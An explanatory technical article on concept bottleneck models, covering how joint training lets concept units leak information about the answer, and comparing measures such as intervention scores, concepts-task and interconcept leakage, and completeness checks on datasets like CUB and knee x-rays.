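# Training concept bottleneck models: how training choices trade task accuracy against the meaning of concepts

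## What a concept bottleneck model is and where its two goals conflict

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties that people have names for, and then predicts the answer from those properties alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form and used knee x-ray grading as an example. A radiologist who grades osteoarthritis looks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow space between the bones, and bases a severity grade on them. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the pixels. A concept bottleneck model has a layer in between with one output per sign, and everything that influences the grade passes through that layer.

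The concept encoder, *g*, maps the x-ray to the signs and is usually a large image network. The label predictor, *f*, maps the signs to the grade and is often just a small network or a single linear layer. For an input $x$, the encoder produces concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the predictor outputs the grade $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Each output of *g* that belongs to one named concept is called a concept unit. Almost any existing network can serve as a starting point. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have as many units as there are concepts, and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. Training requires images labelled with both signs and grade, but the trained model needs only the image.

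There are therefore two penalties. The task loss, $L_Y$, grows when the answer is wrong, and the concept loss, $L_C$, grows when a concept value is wrong. Joint training minimises their weighted sum over the training images:

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$$

Here $c_j$ is the true value of concept *j*, $y$ is the true answer and λ is the concept weight. When λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. Other schedules train *g* and *f* separately. Task accuracy is how often, or how closely, the predicted answers match the true ones, and concept accuracy is the same measure for the predicted concepts.

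The main practical attraction is intervention. If the radiologist sees that the model has marked an image artefact as a bone spur, she can correct that concept value, and the label predictor recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by taking the true values from the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. A network that predicts the signs alongside the grade, with no bottleneck, can't be corrected this way, because changing its sign outputs doesn't change the grade. Intervention only changes a value inside the model, so its effect on the grade isn't evidence of what causes arthritis. Correcting "swelling" could improve the predicted grade even if swelling has no effect on the disease, as long as the two tend to occur together.

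The idea goes back at least to 2009. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained classifiers for describable features of a face, such as age, and used them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used descriptions based on 85 attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training images. End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than such systems. The 2020 paper revived the approach by showing that a deep network with a bottleneck could be nearly as accurate as one without it, and slightly more accurate on knee x-rays. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed just over 100 papers on these models, of which 2 date from 2020, 11 from 2023 and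 50 from 2025. These counts understate the size of the field because they include only the surveyed papers.

### The two standard datasets

Most claims about how to train these models rest on a few datasets, and the two that Koh and colleagues used differ in an important way.

The first is OAI, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The answer is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity score, with its two lowest levels merged, leaving four. The concepts are ten ordinal ratings of bone spurs, hardened bone and joint-space narrowing in different parts of the knee. The original data had 18 such signs, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were too rare to learn because they were absent from at least 95% of the training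 images. Radiologists rated the signs image by image, so two knees with the same grade can have different signs.

The concept labels still depend partly on the grade the model is meant to predict. Apart from joint-space narrowing, radiologists rated the signs only for participants who had reached grade 2 or above in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing ratings to zero, so a zero can mean that a sign was not rated.

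The second dataset, CUB, has a much worse version of this problem. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. The workers were not birders and the labels are noisy. For example, one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled as showing black wings, all of them get that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that hold for at least ten species.

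After this step, each concept label in CUB depends only on the bird's species, which is also what the model has to predict. Males and females of a species get the same labels even where their plumage differs, and a bird whose legs are out of sight still gets a label for leg colour. An encoder could therefore score perfectly on all 112 concepts by recognising the species from any cue and outputting that species' labels. The low concept error that Koh and colleagues report on CUB, about 3%, can't rule this out. Interventions on CUB have the same weakness, since each "true" value that the simulated expert supplies also comes from the species. Koh and colleagues call their intervention results on this dataset optimistic partly for this reason.

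There is some evidence that encoders take the shortcut. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency methods, which estimate which pixels most affect an output, and found that none highlighted the leg for the "leg color" unit in CUB, even when the encoder was trained without the task loss. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports a similar result for CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays. When all images of a class shared the same concept labels, the saliency maps for all the concepts were nearly the same. Saliency maps are imprecise, but this pattern is what one would expect if the labels reward recognising the class.

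(A smaller caution applies to task accuracy. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that its test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the image collection on which Koh and colleagues' bird encoder, like many others, had its first round of training.)

### Entropy and mutual information

Researchers use two quantities from information theory to describe the information a concept unit carries beyond its concept. The entropy of a variable, $H(Z) = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0. The mutual information between two variables, $I(Z;W) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid W)$, is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is 0 when they are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either.

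Suppose we toss two fair coins. Let the concept *C* be "the first coin shows heads" and the answer *Y* be "at least one coin shows heads". *Y* is true with probability 3/4, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the first coin is heads, *Y* is certainly true. If it is tails, *Y* depends on the second coin, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.50 bits, so $I(C;Y)$ = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. A report that conveys *C* perfectly and nothing else therefore provides 0.31 bits of information about *Y*.

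In CUB, the species that the model must predict determines every concept label. All the information in a label is therefore about the species, so the mutual information between the two equals the label's entropy.

### How a correct concept can carry extra information

Suppose a network is trained on photographs of the two coins, with only the first coin as a named concept. Its concept unit outputs the probability that the first coin shows heads. It might output 0.9 when the first coin is heads, 0.1 when both coins are tails, and 0.3 when only the second is heads. Rounding at 0.5 always gives the first coin's state correctly. But a label predictor that answers "yes" to anything above 0.2 also always gets the label right, which would be impossible from the true concept alone. The unit carries all 0.81 bits of information about the label, while the true concept carries 0.31.

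The extra half bit is leakage, which is any information a concept unit carries about the answer or other concepts beyond what the true concept value carries. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists it as the first major problem researchers found in these models.

Joint training rewards this shift because it adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the sum of the two losses, and the task loss depends on those weights through $\hat{c}$. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true value), moving the output from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the concept loss by 0.25 in the quarter of tosses that come up tails then heads, or about 0.06 on average. It lowers the average task loss by up to 0.35, because without the shift the label predictor has to guess whenever the first coin is tails.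 In this toy case, the shift lowers the total loss for any λ below about 5.5. A smaller shift would raise the concept loss even less, and would still help if the label predictor were sensitive enough to detect it.

The damage appears when users intervene on the concept. If the coins come up tails then heads, the unit outputs 0.3 and the model correctly answers "yes". When a user replaces 0.3 with the true value, 0, the answer flips to "no". If users correct the concept on every toss, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though every value they enter is true. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this on the knee x-rays, where replacing the predicted signs with the true ones slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01.

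A model gains more from leakage when a concept is missing, as an experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the model was given concepts for only two of them. A network that received the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), while the jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck model's two units also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although both concepts were independent of that number by construction.

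Leakage can also occur when no concept is missing. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained models on two labelled binary concepts, where the answer was true if either concept was true. They compared a joint model at λ = 1 with a model that could not leak, because its two parts were trained separately and its label predictor received only zeros and ones. When concept outputs were rounded at 0.5, the two models had essentially the same concept accuracy. Before rounding, however, the joint model's outputs for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of these outputs looked more like the answer's distribution than the first concept's.

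Leakage, where concept probabilities carry information beyond the concepts themselves, can occur even when the task loss has no influence on the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to detect fours and fives among handwritten digits, on data with no fours or fives in it, and only afterwards trained a label predictor to tell odd from even using the two probabilities. The true concept values were the same for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A probability reflects how near an image lies to the encoder's boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance varies between images even when none of them is a four.

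Concept accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the conflict between these models' two goals. Koh and colleagues saw no real trade-off between high task accuracy and high concept accuracy, and that may well be right for their two datasets. Leakage lets a model have both, but it reduces concept fidelity. Concept fidelity is how far a unit carries the named concept and nothing else, and how far the label predictor uses it as that concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), however, uses the term for concept accuracy alone.

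Papers also define "leakage" differently. Parisini and colleagues distinguish concepts-task leakage, a surplus of information about the answer, from interconcept leakage, a surplus about other concepts. (If the second coin had its own concept unit, the first unit's half bit about it would be interconcept leakage.) Both definitions compare a trained unit with the true concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead defines task leakage as $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, which holds when the input still contains information about the answer after the true concepts are known. This condition depends on the data and the concept set, not on a trained model. When it holds, leakage is possible, but a given model may not leak.

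Researchers also disagree about how much of this leakage is harmful. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so training may cause the tumour-grade unit to encode that information too. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of gap, arguing that concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model that can't leak will be inaccurate and its concepts still won't fully explain the right answer. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information is in a part of the representation that an intervention doesn't change, and if the label predictor still responds to the part that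 it does.

A single number per concept has no such spare capacity, so correcting the coin unit destroyed the information the label predictor relied on. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound for the simplest models. They differ more for models that have extra channels or use vectors in place of numbers. In those models, accuracy and useful corrections may survive leakage, but a user can no longer trace the whole answer to the named concepts.

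## Measuring whether a concept output still means what its name says

Leakage can leave concept accuracy untouched, so checking whether a concept unit still carries its named concept takes other tests. A small example shows what each of them detects. A jointly trained model has one concept, "bone spurs", and a yes-or-no answer, "severe arthritis". Half of the knees have spurs, half are severe, and spurs and severity agree in 80% of knees. The concept unit outputs one of four values:

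| Bone spurs | Severe | Share of knees | Output of the concept unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40% | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 10% | 0.7 |
| no | yes | 10% | 0.3 |
| no | no | 40% | 0.1 |

The label predictor predicts "yes" when the concept output is 0.9 or 0.3 and "no" when it is 0.7 or 0.1. It is right every time, although the highest accuracy possible from the true concept alone is 80%.

### Concept accuracy

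Rounding the outputs at 0.5 gives the right concept value for every knee, so concept accuracy is 100%. The AUC here is the chance that a random knee with spurs gets a higher output than a random knee without them. It is also 100%, because 0.7 is still above 0.3. Parisini and colleagues found that AUC can separate a leaking model from a clean one in a simple case, but not reliably in more complex ones.

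Low concept accuracy is still a clear warning, since a unit that often gives the wrong value can't represent the concept it is named after. But averaging over concepts can hide such a unit. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic datasets with a known, exact rule linking concepts to answers. In one, models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, using body parts such as feet and antennae. Whether the robot has knees is one of the seven concepts, and the standard model detects it no better than chance. If the model detected the other six perfectly, its average concept accuracy would still be 93%.

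Small errors also add up across concepts. In another of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a Sudoku board is valid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. At a lower image resolution, each concept detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. Both the accuracy for each concept and the share of inputs on which every concept is right are therefore worth reporting.

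### Intervention curves and the intervention score

The intervention curve is a stricter test. It plots task accuracy as true concept values replace the predicted ones, one concept after another. In the knee example, the true values are 1 and 0, which the label predictor never received in training. If it treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, task accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

The shape of the curve depends on the order of the corrections. Parisini and colleagues choose the next concept at random, while Skirzyński and colleagues start with the concepts most likely to change the answer. Once every concept has its true value, the order no longer matters, and Parisini and colleagues base their intervention score on that end point:

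$$S_{int} = A_{ref} - A_{true}$$

$A_{true}$ is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given all the true concept values. $A_{ref}$ is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same design trained separately on the true concepts. A higher score means that the model predicts labels from true concepts less accurately than it could. Comparing with $A_{ref}$ avoids counting the limits of the concept set or of the label predictor's design as leakage.

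However, this comparison can also hide leakage. In the knee example, no label predictor can exceed 80% accuracy using the true concept, so $A_{ref}$ is 80% and the intervention score is 0, even though the correction lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points. If the label predictor predicted "yes" for a concept value of 0, $A_{true}$ would be 50% and the score would be 0.30. The fall in the curve and the score measure different things, so it makes sense to report both.

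Parisini and colleagues used the score to compare pairs of models that look the same by ordinary measures. "Soft" models pass concept probabilities to the label predictor, while "logit" models pass unbounded values. Of the three datasets, TabularToy is a table of numbers with three concepts, and the other two contain computer-generated images of simple shapes.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
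|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The 3dshapes pair is the most striking because concept accuracy was already 1.000, so the interventions corrected essentially nothing. They only replaced graded probabilities with zeros and ones, yet the task accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell from 1.000 to about 0.33.

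The TabularToy gap may come from a mismatch in input scale rather than from leakage. The score is computed by giving the label predictor the true concepts as zeros and ones, but in a logit model 0 means "unsure" and a negative number means "absent". The TabularToy answer is "yes" when at least two of the three concepts are true, and the label predictor is linear. If it had learned to answer "yes" when the three logits sum to more than 0, then given zeros and ones it would wrongly answer "yes" whenever exactly one concept is true. Exactly one concept is true in about 31% of cases in this dataset, which is close to the observed loss of 0.301. The 3dshapes models both use probabilities, so the difference between them is better evidence of leakage.

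Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, while good performance doesn't rule it out. The first claim assumes that the supplied concept values are right. On the robots, the standard model was 84.5% accurate before interventions. Supplying up to three true values per robot raised its accuracy to 91.8%, but supplying values from a language model that looked at the image lowered it to 83.5%. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated a human expert who, like the language model, was right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections brought 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's brought 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

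A curve can also rise less than expected for reasons unrelated to leakage:

- **A concept is missing.** When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept "pointy or flat feet" with six narrower foot types, 40% of the test robots had feet that none of the six described. Even with every concept corrected, the standard model stayed about 2 points below an ordinary network.
- **The label predictor ignores a concept.** They also trained a version whose weight on "has knees" was fixed at zero. It was more accurate before interventions, because it no longer used an unreliable detector. But correcting every concept then gained it only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original.

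Skirzyński and colleagues used a simple control to separate leakage from these other effects. They intervened with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. This corrects nothing, so if accuracy falls, the model must have depended on something in its outputs beyond the rounded values. In the knee example, the rounded answers equal the true values, so accuracy falls by the same 20 points. (Swapping in a separately trained concept encoder is another way to test for this dependence.)

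### The oracle and niche impurity scores

Interventions can reveal that a model uses extra information, but they don't identify what it is about. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores that look for information about other concepts. The oracle impurity score (OIS) requires a small extra network for each pair of concepts, which tries to predict the true value of concept *j* from the output of unit *i*. The AUCs of these networks form a table, $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. A second table, $\pi(c, c)$, contains the AUCs of networks that receive the true value of concept *i* instead. The score measures the distance between the tables:

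$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k} \lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F$$

Here *k* is the number of concepts, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. The second table is needed because true concepts are often related. For example, bone spurs help to predict a narrow joint space even without leakage.

The niche impurity score (NIS) measures how well a group of units that excludes concept *j*'s own unit can jointly predict concept *j*. It therefore captures information about the concept that is spread over several units.

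Parisini and colleagues tested both scores on hard models, the separately trained kind with binary concept values that can't leak. The OIS was clearly above zero for these models, and about as high as for models with a lot of leakage. It also varied widely when measured repeatedly on the same model, because each measurement trains new networks. The NIS did even worse, since it was high for every hard model and tended to be lower for models with more leakage. Parisini and colleagues were arguing for their own alternative, but the OIS formula partly supports their criticism of that score. It squares the differences, so a unit that carries too little information about another concept raises the score just as much as one that carries too much.

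Neither score measures the extra information a concept output carries about the answer. The knee model has only one concept, so its unit has no other concept to predict, and both scores would miss all of its leakage.

### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues' own scores use mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept *i* is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_i)}{H(y)}, \qquad \Delta_i = I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)$$

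Here $\Delta_i$ is how much more information the unit carries about the answer than the true concept does, and the score divides this surplus by the answer's entropy. If the unit carries less, it has learned its concept poorly, which isn't leakage, so the score is 0.

In the knee example, severity has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing whether a knee has spurs leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about severity, so the true concept provides 0.278 bits of information. The unit's output determines severity exactly, so it provides the full bit. CTL is therefore 1 − 0.278 = 0.722, even though concept accuracy is 100% and the intervention score can be 0.

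The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same kind of comparison between two concepts. It first scales the information that two variables share by their entropies:

$$N(a; b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

ICL is the amount by which $N$ is higher for the two units than for the two true concepts, or 0 if it isn't higher:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i; \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i; c_j)\right)$$

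Suppose two concepts are independent and each is true half the time. Unit 1 encodes both concepts, with a different output for each of the four combinations, and unit 2 encodes only its own. Unit 1 has an entropy of 2 bits, unit 2 has 1 bit, and they share 1 bit, so $N$ for the two units is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The true concepts share no information, so ICL is also 0.71.

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs. The separate values show which concepts are risky to correct, since leakage can be heavy in some units and light in others. Real models have continuous outputs, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points. They don't apply the two scores in this form to concept embeddings, because the estimates become biased when a concept is a vector.

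They conclude that one model leaks more than another only if one of its scores is clearly higher and the other is at least comparable. If CTL is higher in one model and ICL in the other, they draw no conclusion. This rule identified the leakier model in all three matched pairs above, while the OIS was too noisy to do so. CTL and ICL were also close to zero for hard models.

Parisini and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict the intervention score. They trained soft and logit models over at least a thousandfold range of concept weights on eight datasets, six of them synthetic. The correlation between CTL and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images, to 0.84 on a version of 3dshapes, and was 0.72 on CUB. All eight correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, though the one for TabularToy with strongly related concepts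 was close to the threshold (p = 0.049). ICL's correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, and five were significant. Three of the OIS's correlations were significant. Only CTL was systematically better than the OIS, although the paper describes both new scores that way. On three of the eight datasets, the OIS correlated slightly more strongly with the intervention score than ICL did.

These correlations support CTL but do not make it a substitute for interventions. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The wide range of concept weights probably strengthens the correlations, since a very low weight raises both leakage and the intervention score. CTL may therefore be less informative for choosing between two similar models. The argument also has some tension, because Parisini and colleagues validate their scores against a measure they consider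 too coarse to detect all leakage.

CTL also compares only amounts of information. Suppose the "bone spurs" unit ignored spurs and tracked joint narrowing instead. If narrowing predicted severity as well as spurs do, CTL would be 0. (Concept accuracy would probably reveal the swap, which is a good reason to keep measuring it.)

### Leakage given all the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that doesn't have this problem:

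$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Leakage can be measured as the information the concept outputs add about the answer when every true concept value is already known. The estimate uses two classifiers that predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the model's concept outputs together. Leakage is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. In the knee example it is 0.722 bits, the same as CTL.

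The two measures disagree when the concept set is complete. If the true concepts determine the answer, $H(y \mid c)$ is 0, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0 regardless of what information the units carry. This happens in Parisini and colleagues' task, where the answer is true if either of two concepts is true. The first unit of their joint model also varied with the answer, so its CTL would be positive, but the outputs add no information about the answer once both true concept values are known. CUB is similar, because a label predictor given the cleaned concept labels can classify the species almost perfectly.

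CTL is the more relevant measure for a user who wants to correct single concepts. Correcting one unit destroys the extra information in it, and the label predictor may have relied on that information even though the other concepts could have supplied it. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is suited to testing whether a model gets information about the answer that its named concepts lack.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure almost entirely in simulations. For the main experiment, they constructed "concept outputs" with a controlled amount of extra information, at 30 levels of leakage, rather than training concept encoders. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the leakage did. Of the classifiers they tried, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave steadier results than random forests or a small neural network. A few estimates in the smallest setting were negative,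 which the true quantity cannot be, so a small value from a small dataset means little. They also did a preliminary check on jointly trained soft models, but used no real-world data.

### Leakage scores and the path to the answer

These leakage scores all describe the concept outputs, but none of them measures whether the answer depends on those outputs. Skirzyński and colleagues show why this matters. They computed CTL and ICL for four designs on the robot images with the narrower foot concepts, and intervened with each model's own answers and with the true values. The last two columns give the change in task accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

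| Design | CTL | ICL | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model leaks the least of the four by CTL and ICL. It computes one encoding of the image and, until someone intervenes, predicts both the concepts and the answer directly from it. Extra information in the concept outputs therefore doesn't help it predict the answer, so they leak very little, but they also don't explain its answers. The model predicts from the concepts only after an intervention, and its accuracy then drops even if the intervention only supplies the model's own concept values, rounded.

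The standard model is the opposite case. Its outputs carry some extra information about the answer, but rounding them costs no accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues trained its label predictor on true concept labels, so it never learned to use the extra information. A positive CTL therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on leakage, and a CTL near zero doesn't prove that it relies on its concepts. (The leakage scores in this table come from a single training run, so the smaller differences between designs may not be reliable.)

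A side channel gives a model a second path to the answer, and researchers have proposed a separate measure for this path, the Sidechannel Independence Score.

### Unfaithful concepts without leakage

The concepts in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model can be wrong even without leakage. Developers build such a model from a trained network whose weights they keep fixed. They train a projection, which turns the network's internal activations into concept scores, and a label predictor that uses those scores. They don't have to label concepts by hand in the task's own images, because they either train the projection on a separate image collection that already has concept labels or take the labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits an image.

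Interventions often damage such models. On a subset of CUB with 25 species, Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with CLIP-based concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised that of a model with human-labelled concepts from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one training run, but the robot images show a similar pattern. There, setting the concepts of a model trained with CLIP labels to their true values lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, and setting them to the model's own answers lowered it by 11.3, so most of the drop didn't come from changing those answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models rely on leakage. But part of the drop could occur because an intervention in these models sets a concept score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and the label predictor may rarely have been trained on so many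 extreme scores at once.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study a different fault, unfaithful projections. They call a projection faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on the task's images. They report that even random projections, whose "concepts" are arbitrary mixtures of activations, can reach competitive task accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness.

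The reason is that a label predictor can undo the mixing. Suppose the activations have hundreds of coordinates but vary along only two directions. Two random mixtures of the coordinates then give two equations in two unknowns, and solving them recovers the original activations. More generally, let the activations be $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ entries, and let the concept scores be $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix and $\sigma$ an invertible function. With at least $m$ scores, the label predictor can compute

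$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which solves the equations. It can then classify the input just as the original network did. Real activations don't lie exactly on a flat subspace, but Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that a flexible enough label predictor could do something similar if they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give two causes of unfaithful projections, one of which is that a concept may look different in the task's images than in the separate image collection used to train the projection. The concept error on the task is at most the error on the separate collection plus terms that include a measure of how much the two sets of images differ. They estimate this difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does this easily, the concepts may be wrong, but this isn't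 proof, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

The other cause is bad labels from a vision-language model. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but consistent ones, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together, make the projection learn the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure how systematic the errors are as well as how large.

Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that these problems remain even without leakage. A "clouds" unit that outputs 1 for any sky and 0 otherwise may carry no more information about the answer than the true concept does. Its CTL would then be 0, even though it detects sky rather than clouds.

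A faithful unit can also leak. By their definition, the ideal unit outputs the probability of the concept for each image, and these probabilities can carry extra information, as they did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits.

### Which part of the image a unit responds to

Concept accuracy, interventions and leakage scores all treat the concept labels as correct, so they can't detect faults in the labels. For example, suppose an encoder takes the species shortcut in CUB and outputs exact zeros and ones that match the labels. It has perfect concept accuracy, and the intervention score, CTL, ICL and Makonnen and colleagues' measure are all 0, but its "leg colour" unit doesn't indicate the colour of the legs in the picture.

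To find this fault, a researcher has to test which pixels the unit responds to. The saliency maps described earlier are one way to do this, but editing the image is more direct. The leg-colour unit's output should change when someone recolours the legs but not when they recolour the beak. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a similar edit as a form of intervention, in which a user enhances the dots on a photographed skin lesion so that the concept detector picks them up. Synthetic images make this test much cleaner, because a researcher can draw the same robot with and without antennae and change nothing else.

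Real photographs are harder to edit without side effects. Covering a bird's legs with a grey box creates an image unlike any in the training data, and the unit may respond to the box. Some concepts, such as a bird's overall size, have no single region to cover. Even a unit that responds to the right region can leak. The "bone spurs" unit in the knee example might depend only on the pixels that show the spurs, but still output 0.9 for the large spurs typical of severe knees and 0.7 for smaller ones.

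## Checking the concept set and the label predictor before training

Leakage scores and interventions require a trained model, but developers can estimate much of the incentive for leakage before training. Joint training rewards leakage only when extra information in the concept units lowers the task loss. If the label predictor can be as accurate with the true concept values as with the image, and the encoder predicts those values well, extra information will do little to lower that loss.

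### Completeness and the reference accuracy

A concept set is complete when it contains all the information in the input that bears on the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

where $X$ is the input, $C$ the true concept values and $Y$ the answer. In the two-coin example, this quantity is the half bit about the answer that the first coin leaves open.

Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, but comparing two models gives an estimate. The first is the label predictor, trained on the true concept labels instead of an encoder's outputs. Its accuracy on held-out data is the reference accuracy, $A_{ref}$, in the intervention score. This predictor takes little compute to train because its input is a short list of numbers. The second is an unrestricted network that predicts the answer directly from the input.

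Comparing losses shows more precisely what the gap between the two models consists of. With cross-entropy, the average loss of a label predictor $q$ on the true concepts is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid C)] = H(Y \mid C) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid C) \,\|\, q(Y \mid C)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones. An ideal unrestricted network has a loss of $H(Y \mid X)$. If the image determines the concepts, subtracting that loss from the sum of the two terms leaves a gap of $I(Y; X \mid C)$ plus the divergence. The gap can come from missing concepts or from a label predictor that can't make full use of the ones it has. For the coins, the gap is the 0.35 by which leakage could lower the task loss.

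The estimate can be too low if the concept labels contain information that the image doesn't, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of sight. Training the second network on the image and the true concepts together avoids this problem.

The meaning of a high reference accuracy also depends on how the concepts were labeled. CUB's concept labels follow the species, so high accuracy shows only that the species have different labels, not that the features visible in a photograph are enough to identify the bird.

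A small gap also doesn't rule out leakage, which Parisini and colleagues found even in a model with no missing concepts. Real encoders often make uncertain concept predictions, and the task loss can still push these towards whatever values produce the right answer.

### What happens when concepts are missing

Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three synthetic datasets and measured the reference accuracy again. In a separate experiment, they kept all the concepts but gave a linear label predictor a task that was meant to be non-linear.

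| Dataset | Original set-up | Concepts removed | Linear predictor, non-linear task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.687 |
| dSprites | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| 3dshapes | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.859 |

Removing concepts lowers accuracy by about as much as expected if the predictor guesses whenever the remaining concepts don't determine the label. In TabularToy, the label is the majority of three concepts, so with one removed, the other two determine it only when they agree, which happens in about 58% of cases. Guessing in the other 42% is right half the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.58 + 0.21 = 0.79. In dSprites, the two removed concepts matter only when the picture shows a heart, which is a third of the time. The predictor then has to guess among four classes, so its expected accuracy is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

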